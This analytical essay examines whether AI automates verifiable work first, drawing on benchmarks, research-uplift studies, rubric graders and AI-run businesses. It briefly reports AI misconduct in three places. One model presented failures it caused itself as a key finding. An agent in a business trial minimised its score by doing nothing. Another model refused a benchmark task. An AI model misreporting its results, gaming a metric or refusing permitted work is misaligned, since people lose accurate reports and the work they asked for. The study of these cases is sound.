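A model can also be familiar with a kind of task without having seen the particular program. METR has suggested that agents do better on MirrorCode than on its own task suite because MirrorCode tasks come with a precise, checkable specification, because AI companies already train on similar tasks, or both. These explanations are hard to separate, since companies are likely to train on rewriting programs because the results are easy to check.

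MirrorCode's leaderboard could help test whether easy checking explains agents' success on very long tasks. Agents write most programs in both Go, which is popular, and Ada, which is rare in training data. The tests and the original program are the same for both, so if agents do much worse in Ada, the quality of the check can't explain the gap.

### Work that is easy to divide

A reader who replied to Greenblatt's post online offered a different explanation: these tasks are long but easy to delegate. The reader proposed measuring a task by how long each person would need to stay on the project if there were an unlimited supply of people, rather than by how long one expert would take. When a program being rebuilt has tests and a working original, someone new can pick a failing test, run the original to see what should happen, write the missing code and check that nothing else broke. Each person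 might need only a few days. By this measure, the horizon on Greenblatt's projects could be days or a week, even though one person would need months or years to do everything.

If the reply is right, the agents should also fail as a huge team working this way would, by making many mistakes wherever the tests didn't reach and writing code that is hard to maintain. Greenblatt's projects had both problems. The agents that ported Bun divided the work in much the same way, by compiler error and failing test file, and the port had regressions that its tests missed.

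Greenblatt agreed that the horizon might be only a few days on this definition. But he pointed out that if an agent can do a week of work and then hand it over to another copy, it could be far more useful than an ordinary one-week horizon suggests. Agents may also be better than people at handovers, because they can quickly absorb a project's written notes.

Division and checking aren't entirely separate explanations, because good tests help make the work divisible. Someone who has seen only a small part of a program can safely change it if the tests will show whether anything else has broken. Without the tests, they would need to understand much more of the program first.

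The explanations make different predictions about software that is easy to test but hard to build in pieces. Greenblatt's example is programs that run on several computers at once. Suppose two people move the same meeting in a shared calendar while both are offline. The program has to merge their changes the same way on every device, whatever order they arrive in. A tester can easily generate thousands of such cases, and if the devices end up showing different times, there is a bug. But fixing one case may break another until someone finds a design that works for all of them. If easy checking matters most, agents should do nearly as well on this kind of software as on a port of the same length. If being able to divide the work matters more, they should do much worse, which is what Greenblatt expects.

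METR's task data give no reason to think that a task's divisibility explains success on long tasks better than its verifiability does. GPT-5.4 also judged whether a task consisted of many short parts, whether a team could finish it much faster than one person, and whether experts could take turns without losing much time. The researcher found little or no support for any of the explanations tested, including verifiability.

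### A scored benchmark that didn't speed up

Karpathy notes that companies must also choose to train on a task, so a different kind of test could look for tasks that a program can score but that companies haven't focused on. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes one.

In the study, Epoch tested whether AI progress had sped up on four measures: a general index of ability, METR's time horizon, a combined math score, and WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. For each, Epoch fitted several curves to earlier results and checked which best predicted later ones. Progress had clearly accelerated on the first three, where the best fit was a separate, steeper trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best, with no sign of a speed-up.

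WeirdML V2 is also scored automatically, by the share of data that a model's code classifies correctly. It didn't show the acceleration seen elsewhere, so automatic scoring wasn't enough to produce it. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on conditions like WeirdML's, where a model has no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. If so, training focus would be a separate predictor from verifiability.

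Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. WeirdML's limit of five attempts also prevents the long cycle of testing and repair that Greenblatt describes. The benchmark may therefore be closer to his second group than his first, in which case his ranking would predict slower progress regardless of what companies trained on.

Differences between companies also hint that training choices matter. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's math index but scored 164 on its software index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Programs can check answers in both fields, so verifiability doesn't explain why each model leads in a different one. The companies may have put their effort into different subjects, though the software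 gap is only three points and the models differ in many other ways.

Giving models hundreds of attempts on WeirdML would help separate the two explanations. If newer models then pulled further ahead of older ones, the limit on retries was probably hiding their progress. If the gap did not widen, a lack of relevant training would be the more likely explanation.

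## Research work by AI, with and without automatic checks

If verifiability matters more than how routine the work is, agents should do well even on unsolved research problems, provided that a program can check the answer. Mathematics is the best place to test this, because when someone writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones. In the retry formula, f is then close to zero, so a proof that passes is almost certainly right even if each attempt had a tiny chance of success. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

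In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, or up to 880,000 agent-hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Someone who thought AI would automate routine work first would have had no reason to expect this result.

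It is less clear who had the main idea. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen it. Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*, describes a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup with no outside force that Buckmaster and Alpöge released in November, along with a computer-checkable version. The dispute matters because Greenblatt expected very long time horizons only on tasks that need few new ideas. If OpenAI's agents found the method themselves, a reliable check and an enormous search can produce new ideas too. If the method came from people, the agents did the long, checkable part of the work and people did the part that no program could check.

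That same September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that the real goal is understanding, that solving problems is only a proxy for it, and that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. The proxy probably worked well when people had to develop and explain new theory to solve a hard problem. But a proof checker accepts a valid proof whether or not anyone learns from it, much as code can pass a test suite even if developers would refuse to maintain it. The medalists' argument is compatible with verifiable work being automated first, since their objection is that the verifiable part of mathematics isn't the part they value most.

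### Which parts of AI research have a check

AI research includes both work that is as easy to check as a software port and work that nobody can check for years. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt concluded that most of it falls outside his easy category, either because checking it takes a lot of resources or because the work needs judgment. The table follows his breakdown.

| Part of AI research | How someone can check it | Cost of a check |
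|---|---|---|
| Writing a fast implementation of a precise specification | Compare it with a slow version known to be right | Low |
| Small experiments, such as trying different prompts | Look at a benchmark score | Low, if a good benchmark exists |
| Changing how a company trains its largest models | Train a model and measure it | Very high |
| Interpreting results | Run more experiments, ask other researchers | Varies |
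| Choosing a question | Wait to see whether the answer proves useful | Often years |

The work in the first row resembles a migration. A researcher has a simple but slow program for a new kind of neural network, and an agent writes a fast version, runs both on small inputs and compares the outputs. This comparison often stops working at full scale. For instance, letting chips run without waiting for one another can speed up training, but it also changes the resulting model slightly. The outputs no longer match, and only an expensive training run will show whether the new model is worse.

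Greenblatt wasn't sure how to classify two other jobs, collecting data and building the practice tasks that companies use to train their models. Flawed practice tasks are hard to recognize, and it isn't clear how much damage a large number of them would do.

He expected that agents excelling only at the easy parts would speed research up moderately, until something else held companies back. Suppose the checkable parts take up 60% of researchers' time and agents make them instant. The other 40% takes as long as before, so research goes 2.5 times as fast, and better agents can't increase that unless they also help with the rest. But researchers could change how they work by running huge numbers of cheap experiments instead of a few well-chosen ones. Greenblatt thinks that if checkable work became extremely cheap, some change like this would speed up progress massively.

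Agents are speeding up the parts of research that are easy to check. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This task is easy to check because anyone can time a script. But METR didn't run the same comparison on a task that is hard to check, so the gain may have little to do with checking.

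Agents' success rates at OpenAI don't closely match how easy the work is to verify. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents finish 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a trained model. Inference code should be fairly easy to test, since it has to produce the right outputs quickly, while watching a training run for signs of trouble seems to require more interpretation. The most likely explanation is that the inference-code tasks were harder, which again suggests that an automatic check doesn't make up for a task's difficulty.

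### Research taste with a score

Research taste is judgment about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing and what results mean. In spring 2026, Greenblatt thought AI was at least several years from getting more out of expensive computing than the best human experts do, and that doing so would speed up research enormously. By October, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had found a model that seemed to reach that point on small problems.

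To separate taste from programming, their benchmark has the model being tested describe experiments in words, while a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same budget. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best expert attempt on a task became its baseline.

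A model's score is its compute multiplier. If the best expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach some result and the model reached the same result in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one task, so the average covers the other seven. Multipliers often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks, so the average doesn't mean that the model beat the experts on every task. In one respect the comparison favored the experts, since Jaffe and Sherburn compared the experts' best attempt with the average of the model's six. The model cost $282 per attempt, about one-thirtieth of the experts' $9,123.

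Every task has a measurable score, though. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the real tasks secret but published a similar one that they didn't use. The researcher has to choose 500 million tokens (word fragments) from about 5 billion tokens of messy web text in nine languages. A small model trains on the selection, and the score is how well it predicts unseen text, with all nine languages counting equally. Choosing the text takes some judgment. For example, the pool has only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so giving Zulu an equal share would mean repeating its text between four and five times. The researcher can test whether that is worthwhile by trying it. Scoring on the real tasks typically takes under ten minutes, and Jaffe and Sherburn call the tasks "deliberately easy to verify".

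They also wrote versions of four of the tasks in which the model received no scores and wasn't told how its work would be graded. The models were roughly half as efficient on these versions. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. This is the kind of comparison needed to test the claim about verifiability, because the tasks and models stay the same and only the check changes. With only four tasks, however, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score, and they would probably have done worse without it too.

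Both models lost a similar proportion without the score, so the newer one was ahead by a factor of 8 with it and about 9.5 without it. METR's early time-horizon data had the same pattern for messier tasks. If that pattern holds more widely, work without a good check lags behind, but the gap doesn't widen. The agents may have reduced the loss by building their own checks, which they did in almost every attempt. Claude Opus 5.0 often looked for public data resembling what it guessed the graders would use. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the real ones poorly.

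Even with a score, models were worse than the experts at interpreting results. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores, so a small improvement may be luck. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was luck.

The models also didn't need original ideas to do well. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the final submissions, and none contained a component new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the tasks may not reward invention within 40 hours of chip time.

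Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much compute they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Models are quickly getting better at reaching a good result with little compute, but more slowly at improving on that result. TasteVal gives everyone the question at the start, so it can't measure whether a model would have chosen a good question.

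### Research without a score

Epoch AI has tested AI models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results against written criteria for what an employee should deliver (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% means that Epoch would be happy to automate the task. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch's general index of AI ability.

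The models generally did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Every program had run as instructed, so no ordinary test would have caught the mistake. In the November round, models often relied on their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people, a preference that makes them poor substitutes for an automatic check.

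The headline result that no model passed any task is a little misleading. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining tasks will always look too hard for them. Two Claude models also matched the standard of a contractor, though not an employee, at analyzing a data center.

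METR had similar results on judgment. For the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The choice of research question is even harder to assess. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the political scientists Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics, each pairing an important question with a way to answer it. PhD candidates and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading scholar in the field, without knowing which was which. The graders preferred GPT-4's study designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but they preferred the designs of almost every model released in 2026 to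 his. They still judged Snyder's questions more important than those of most of the models.

The same split appears in politics, a field far from AI research. Experts share principles of good study design, and a reader can check a proposal against them. But Hall and Myers found that their human graders did not consistently agree on the quality of the questions. This makes the models' failure hard to interpret, since there may be no common standard to judge them by. It also means that the work fails Wei's first condition, that everyone agrees on what a good solution is.

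Anthropic tried to get around this with TASTE, a benchmark built from cases on which AI safety researchers did agree. For each of 92 pairs of research proposals, a model has to pick the one that researchers preferred. Other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model may be barely better than chance or not far behind researchers.

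### How much faster the companies are moving

Evidence from inside AI companies conflicts on how much AI speeds up research. In October, Decrypt (2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress.

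Code is the easiest part of the work to check, so the 88% figure seems to count against the prediction that people step in less where checks are better. But the measure is so broad that it would include all of Bun's Rust port, because Sumner supervised the agents. It would be more useful to know whether people spent less time per change when the change had good tests.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic in a late-November interview, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). In October, the company had attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment. Both accounts could be true if each advance is harder than the last, since AI might then be contributing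 a lot just to keep progress on its old trend. The October figures are still the better evidence because they come from measurements.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's conclusion about Anthropic, which is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks that most of the acceleration is probably due to AI doing research work. If AI alone had doubled the speed of research, it would have had to help with at least half of the work, by the same arithmetic as before. The checkable parts alone could explain the doubling only if they made up at least half of the work.

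Outsiders can't tell which parts sped up. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI's account of its own work comes closest to the split that verifiability predicts. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Much of the difference between the intern and the researcher is presumably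 the ability to choose and judge ideas.

### Does the gap mean that automated research is far off?

Some researchers think companies can't train models on research taste as they train them on code, because peer review often can't establish how much an idea matters and the real test takes years. They think substitutes such as AI judges or simulated research won't be good enough. On this view, the impressive results on ports and proofs are weak evidence of when AI will be able to replace a researcher.

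One AI safety researcher challenged this by asking 12 models released over several years, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce a 2018 experiment in which two players argue about a handwritten digit. One player tells the truth and the other lies, and they take turns revealing pixels to a judge that sees only six of them. The researcher listed 14 things a correct program had to do and counted how many each attempt got right.

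Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, so a pass/fail test would have shown years of failure followed by a sudden success. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, and some of the later attempts came very close to working. In one, a missing minus sign on the liar's turns made the two players cooperate instead of compete.

The researcher concluded that people who judge AI's research ideas as either useful or useless may be missing steady improvement in ideas that aren't yet useful. The researcher also concluded that a task can look uncheckable because the attempts are so bad. In 2023, a check would have shown almost no difference between attempts, but the same 14 requirements later separated better attempts from worse ones.

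Epoch's results support the first conclusion. If Epoch graded both rounds the same way, the best average rose from 65% to 82% within a month while the number of tasks passed stayed at zero. The second conclusion is weaker. The researcher could list 14 requirements because the experiment had already been published, and nobody has such a list for judging whether a new question is worth asking. The example also rests on one task with three attempts per model.

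The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, has sharply shortened its AI timelines. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published on November 10, all the authors expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Before this update, even the author with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance of that happening before 2029. They now give a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

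In spring, Greenblatt gave about a 30% chance that, by the end of 2028, a leading AI company would be better off losing its human researchers than going back to 2020-era AI. Naam objects to the fast forecasts because the length of tasks that agents can complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario implied. Much of the disagreement is about how far skill at checkable work carries over to work that is harder to check.

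Greenblatt doubts that taste carries over well between fields. He thinks it comes either from reinforcement learning in the same field or from pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, and that pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If he is right, AI will keep improving faster at code than at judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that companies may not yet be training for experimental taste, in which case the rapid gains on TasteVal are a byproduct of other training. That would be good evidence of transfer, but only to similar tasks, because the TasteVal tasks also come with a fast and reliable score.

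Their own forecast extrapolates much further. When they put their growth rate into a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, using one author's August settings, the median date for superintelligent AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They assumed that the skills they hadn't measured, including choosing problems, improve as fast as the ones they had. Hall and Myers's results give some reason to doubt that, since the 2026 models overtook Snyder on design but mostly not on questions.

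Forecasters also disagree about how much judgment AI research needs. Greenblatt believes a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting work, so agents with the taste of a mediocre but very fast engineer would help a great deal while people supplied the ideas. That would be enough to speed up progress a lot, but perhaps not enough to make the speed-up sustain itself. In a second calculation, Jaffe and Sherburn found that AI progress could sustain itself across most of the plausible range if AI ran all the research. If a third of the budget still went to human researchers, this held only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

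Agents can sometimes make up for poor judgment by doing more work. On small AI safety projects, Greenblatt often got around his agents' bad choices by having them do everything more thoroughly, including much work of little value. This is affordable when an experiment costs a few dollars, but not when it means training a large model. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of speed at Anthropic already rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large gain. He still thinks a shortage could hold research back later, and that some new methods may work only at a scale too large to test cheaply.

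## Office and organizational work with late or disputed results

Most people work in neither software nor research, so a claim about which work AI automates first should also hold for clerks, managers and shopkeepers. A fair test needs ratings of how easy the work is to check, made before anyone knows which work was automated. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) provides ratings close to these for 17,951 tasks in 894 US occupations.

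### An index of what AI can learn

The Reinforcement Learning Feasibility Index estimates how easily a company could train a model on a task by scoring its repeated attempts. A language model, mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash, first identifies the tasks that require a physical body. These tasks, 40.7% of the total, score zero. The model then rates the others from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions.

| Dimension | Worst for training (1) | Best for training (10) |
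|---|---|---|
| Verification | Rare experts disagree, with nothing to inspect | A program gives a definite verdict |
| Simulation | Needs live markets or people with real stakes | Fully digital and very cheap to copy |
| Information | Critical knowledge is unwritten or physical | Everything relevant is in digital form |
| Variety | Every case is unique | Every case has the same structure |
| Depth | Dozens of decisions that depend on each other | A single step |
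| Feedback | Rare, late and general | Constant, immediate and specific |
| Tools | Complicated software that needs a mouse | Text, code or an interface for programs |
| Output | Nothing tangible | A finished product that anyone can grade separately |

The index is the average of the eight ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

index = (average rating − 1) / 9 × 100.

An occupation's score is the average for its tasks, with important tasks counting for more.

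Because all eight dimensions have equal weight, a task can score well even if it is hard to check. Suppose the monthly status report is rated 3 for verification, 4 for feedback, 5 for information, 6 for simulation, 8 each for variety and depth, and 9 each for tools and output. These invented ratings average 6.5, which gives an index of 61. Bookkeepers score about the same, 62, even though a program can check much of their work but can't tell whether a status report is right.

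The highest scores go to data entry keyers (71), correspondence clerks (69) and proofreaders (69). A prediction that routine work will be automated first would pick out much the same jobs. This is partly because the index's ratings for variety and depth give routine tasks higher scores. The eight ratings also tend to be positively correlated, so the index can't separate the effect of verifiability from that of routine.

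The new index differs more from the older exposure index by Eloundou and colleagues, which rates whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Power plant operators rank low on the older index because they work little with text, but high on the new one because instruments quickly show the results of what they do. Physicians rank high on the older index because a language model can speed up their paperwork, but low on the new one because patients vary and it can take months to learn whether a treatment worked.

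Across all occupations, the two indices have a correlation of 0.88, largely because physical work scores low on both. Among tasks that don't require a body, the correlation is only 0.15. Office work would therefore be a good test of which index predicts better, if there were data on what firms have automated.

The only test against outcomes so far uses job openings. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, openings in an occupation fell by 2.9%, relative to similar occupations, for each standard deviation higher it scored on the new index. If the index were unrelated to openings, a difference at least this large would still arise about one time in twelve. Most of the decline seems to have come after late 2024, which fits the growing use of reinforcement learning. But the analysis doesn't control for the older index, so general exposure to language models could explain the decline just as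 well.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink say that they measure exposure, not automation, which also depends on costs, wages and law. For example, a company could let a model make thousands of mistakes in a simulated power plant, but its owners would still hesitate to let the model run a real one. They leave a comparison between exposure and observed adoption to later work.

### When checking costs too much

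The index doesn't put a price on checking or on mistakes. Catalini, Hui and Wu do so in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, a company can safely automate a task only if two conditions hold:

- The agent costs less than paying a person to do the task.
- Checking the result costs less than the company's budget for checking.

They calculate the cost of checking as

checker's wage × time until the result is known / checker's experience.

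The delay matters because whoever approves the work is responsible for it until the result is known. Experience helps because an expert can often foresee the result. In the table below, an experience of 10 means that the checker can judge the result in a tenth of the time others would have to wait to learn it. All the numbers are invented.

| | Port the calendar program | Decide whether to merge two support teams |
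|---|---|---|
| Cost of a person | 120 hours at $100 = $12,000 | 40 hours at $150 = $6,000 |
| Cost of the agent | $400 | $50 |
| Time until the result is known | 20 working hours | 2,000 working hours (a year) |
| Checker's experience | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of checking | $100 × 20 / 10 = $200 | $150 × 2,000 / 10 = $30,000 |
| Budget for checking | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Safe to automate? | Yes | No |

The agent is far cheaper than a person in both cases, so whether to use it depends on the cost of checking its work. To bring the merger within budget, the company would need a checker with an experience above 60, who could judge in about 33 hours what everyone else will know in a year. Such people may exist, but they are hard to identify in advance because their past decisions took just as long to prove right or wrong.

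The model also includes the work of checking a decision only when an agent makes it. If a manager decides to merge the teams, nobody will know for a year whether that was right either. A company that rejects the agent because its decision is hard to check still gets an unverified decision, but from someone who has a track record and can be held responsible.

Companies may also use the agent when checking its work is too expensive. Suppose the agent is ten percentage points more likely than the manager to choose wrongly, and a wrong choice does $200,000 of harm, mostly to employees who lose their jobs and customers who wait longer for help. The expected extra harm is $20,000, more than three times the $5,950 that the agent saves. But if the company bears only a fifth of the harm, its expected extra loss is $4,000, so using the agent is profitable. It stops being profitable once the company's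 share exceeds about 30%.

Delay makes the harm easy to miss. After the merger, the number of customer questions answered per hour might rise for months before the most experienced employees leave. Catalini, Hui and Wu give the example of Zillow Offers, the home-buying business that collapsed in 2021. Its pricing algorithm systematically overvalued homes, and the risk built up unnoticed.

They expect companies to keep paying experts to check work in fields such as healthcare, finance and defense, where failures are expensive for the company responsible. Where harm is spread thinly and enforcement is weak, they expect companies to skip the checking. If they are right, verifiability is a better predictor of which work companies can automate safely than of which work they automate first. Companies could automate hard-to-check work early if it carries little liability, and hold off on easily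 checked work if a rare mistake would be ruinous. This argument is theoretical, though, and doesn't measure how often companies behave this way.

### Turning judgment into a checklist

Office work may become easier to check. Karpathy has suggested that a panel of language models could judge almost anything. In a version of this idea for office work, experts list what good work must contain, and a model marks each item as met or unmet.

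*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate the marking is on 24 investment-banking tasks, such as building a financial model of a merger. The tasks came from a benchmark whose tasks take a banker five hours on average. Experts had written between 67 and 128 criteria for each task, 2,464 in total. For each task, two bankers marked one agent's attempt against every criterion. They agreed 92.1% of the time, and a senior reviewer settled the disagreements. A second test covered personal-assistant work, such as managing a calendar and sending messages.

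The table shows how often Gandalf, the team's own grader and the most accurate of the four it tested, disagreed with the human verdicts.

| What the criterion covers | Error rate in banking | Error rate in assistant work |
|---|---|---|
| Literal data, such as a figure copied from a source | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Whether the required parts are there | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| Calculations | 7.0% | not measured |
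| Strategic narrative and required disclosures | 10.3% | 13.6% |
| Whether values match across files or sheets | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| Visual presentation | 16.1% | not measured |
| All criteria | 9.2% | 5.3% |

Gandalf made two to four times as many errors on strategic narrative as on literal data, as we would expect if judgment is harder to check than fact. But in banking it did even worse on whether values matched across files, which is a question of fact, so finding the evidence can apparently be as hard as interpreting it. The narrative category in banking also mixes legal disclaimers with the reasons for an acquisition, and the assistant version has only 66 criteria, so its 13.6% error rate amounts to about nine errors.

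Gandalf's error rate was 9.2%, and the bankers made mistakes too. If the senior reviewer only settled their disagreements, each banker was wrong about 4% of the time on average. The published accuracy figures imply that Gandalf passed about 13% of the criteria that the work hadn't met and failed about 7% of those it had. If errors were independent, flawless work judged on 104 criteria, the median for a task, would pass them all only about once in 2,000 times. Errors are probably not independent, but a company still couldn't require a perfect score, whereas the owner of a migrated program can require every test to pass.

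The total score can still rank attempts, because better work will usually meet more criteria. That ranking may be good enough for training, and it satisfies Wei's condition that a check should give more than a pass or fail. But Dücker and colleagues didn't test whether a more accurate grader leads to better-trained agents.

Someone also has to write the checklist, and an expert who lists a hundred criteria has already made many of the judgments the task requires. The list covers only what the expert thought of. A grader can check that a presentation gives a reason for an acquisition and that the reason fits the financial analysis, but it may take years to find out whether the acquisition was a good idea.

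In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to check office work without a checklist. They had a model attempt each task ten times, then gave it all ten results and the source files. Trusting whatever most attempts agree on works badly. On tasks from banking, law and consulting, when all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right in 74% of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47%.

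This supports Catalini, Hui and Wu's warning that using AI to check AI makes checking look easy, but the two may share blind spots, so the checker approves the errors it should catch.

Zhang's team got better results by making the model look for evidence. In their example, three attempts report a company's annual revenue. Two give 100 million dollars and one gives 120 million. The checker finds that the lower figure comes from a draft that the final report replaced. It also checks the currency, which is dollars in all three attempts, and finds that the amount is in euros. Across five benchmarks, checking and revising raised scores over a single attempt by 6.2 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8.

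A checker with the same files but without the team's procedure and instructions achieved about half the improvement when the task was only to choose the best of the ten attempts. The instructions describe common mistakes, such as a growth rate that doesn't cover the years in its label. People supplied much of this knowledge, although the model could also learn such rules from its own failures if someone graded its practice tasks.

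People can make some office work more verifiable, especially when the answer already exists somewhere. They can check a revenue figure against the final report, much as they can check a replacement program against the old one. But they have no existing record for checking a prediction of how many employees will resign next year if the company merges its support teams.

### Agents in charge of a business

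A simulation can supply such results early. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a simulated vending machine business for a year and are scored on their final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515 over five runs. A model can repeat the year any number of times and get a score for each run, so the benchmark meets Karpathy's three conditions for practice.

Andon Labs, the AI safety startup behind the benchmark, also lets agents run real businesses. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* compares Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each of which started five businesses. Each business began on November 30 with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The agents had 77 hours and no human help. They couldn't contact strangers to sell to them. They had to sell something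 customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot, and deliver it within 24 hours.

All 15 businesses lost money. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of $203 per business, while Gemini 4 Neon made the other sale and lost $256. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it lost only $89. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs said Astra had concluded that doing nothing was the most profitable choice, and that this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data.

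These losses are weak evidence about whether agents can run a business, because most new businesses lose money in their first three days and the trial included no people for comparison. The trial is more useful as an example of a check that comes too early. A bank balance is objective, easy to read and hard to dispute, but after 77 hours it favors an agent that doesn't try. Agents trained on this score might well learn to do nothing. Waiting two years would give a better result, but only one per business, and a change in the economy could affect it more than anything the agent did.

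The simulation and the real trial used different models and different kinds of business, so the gap between their results doesn't measure how much a fast check helps. Still, real customers can ignore an advertisement for unknown reasons, unlike simulated ones, which behave as their designers decided.

Mistakes in the real world are also harder to undo. In April 2026, Andon Labs put an agent built on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. By mid-May it had spent more than $16,000 and taken in $5,700, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Some of the money went to setup, much of which the agent handled well, including getting permits for outdoor seating. But it bought 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on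 others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

The café can't redo a lunch service after running out of bread, whereas Sumner could restart the Bun port when the first attempt broke down. But a lack of verifiability doesn't explain these mistakes, because a simple program could have checked each order against the stock and the menu before payment. Andon Labs blames the agent's limited memory, since the agent forgot what it had already ordered. A newer model or an ordinary inventory system might fix much of this.

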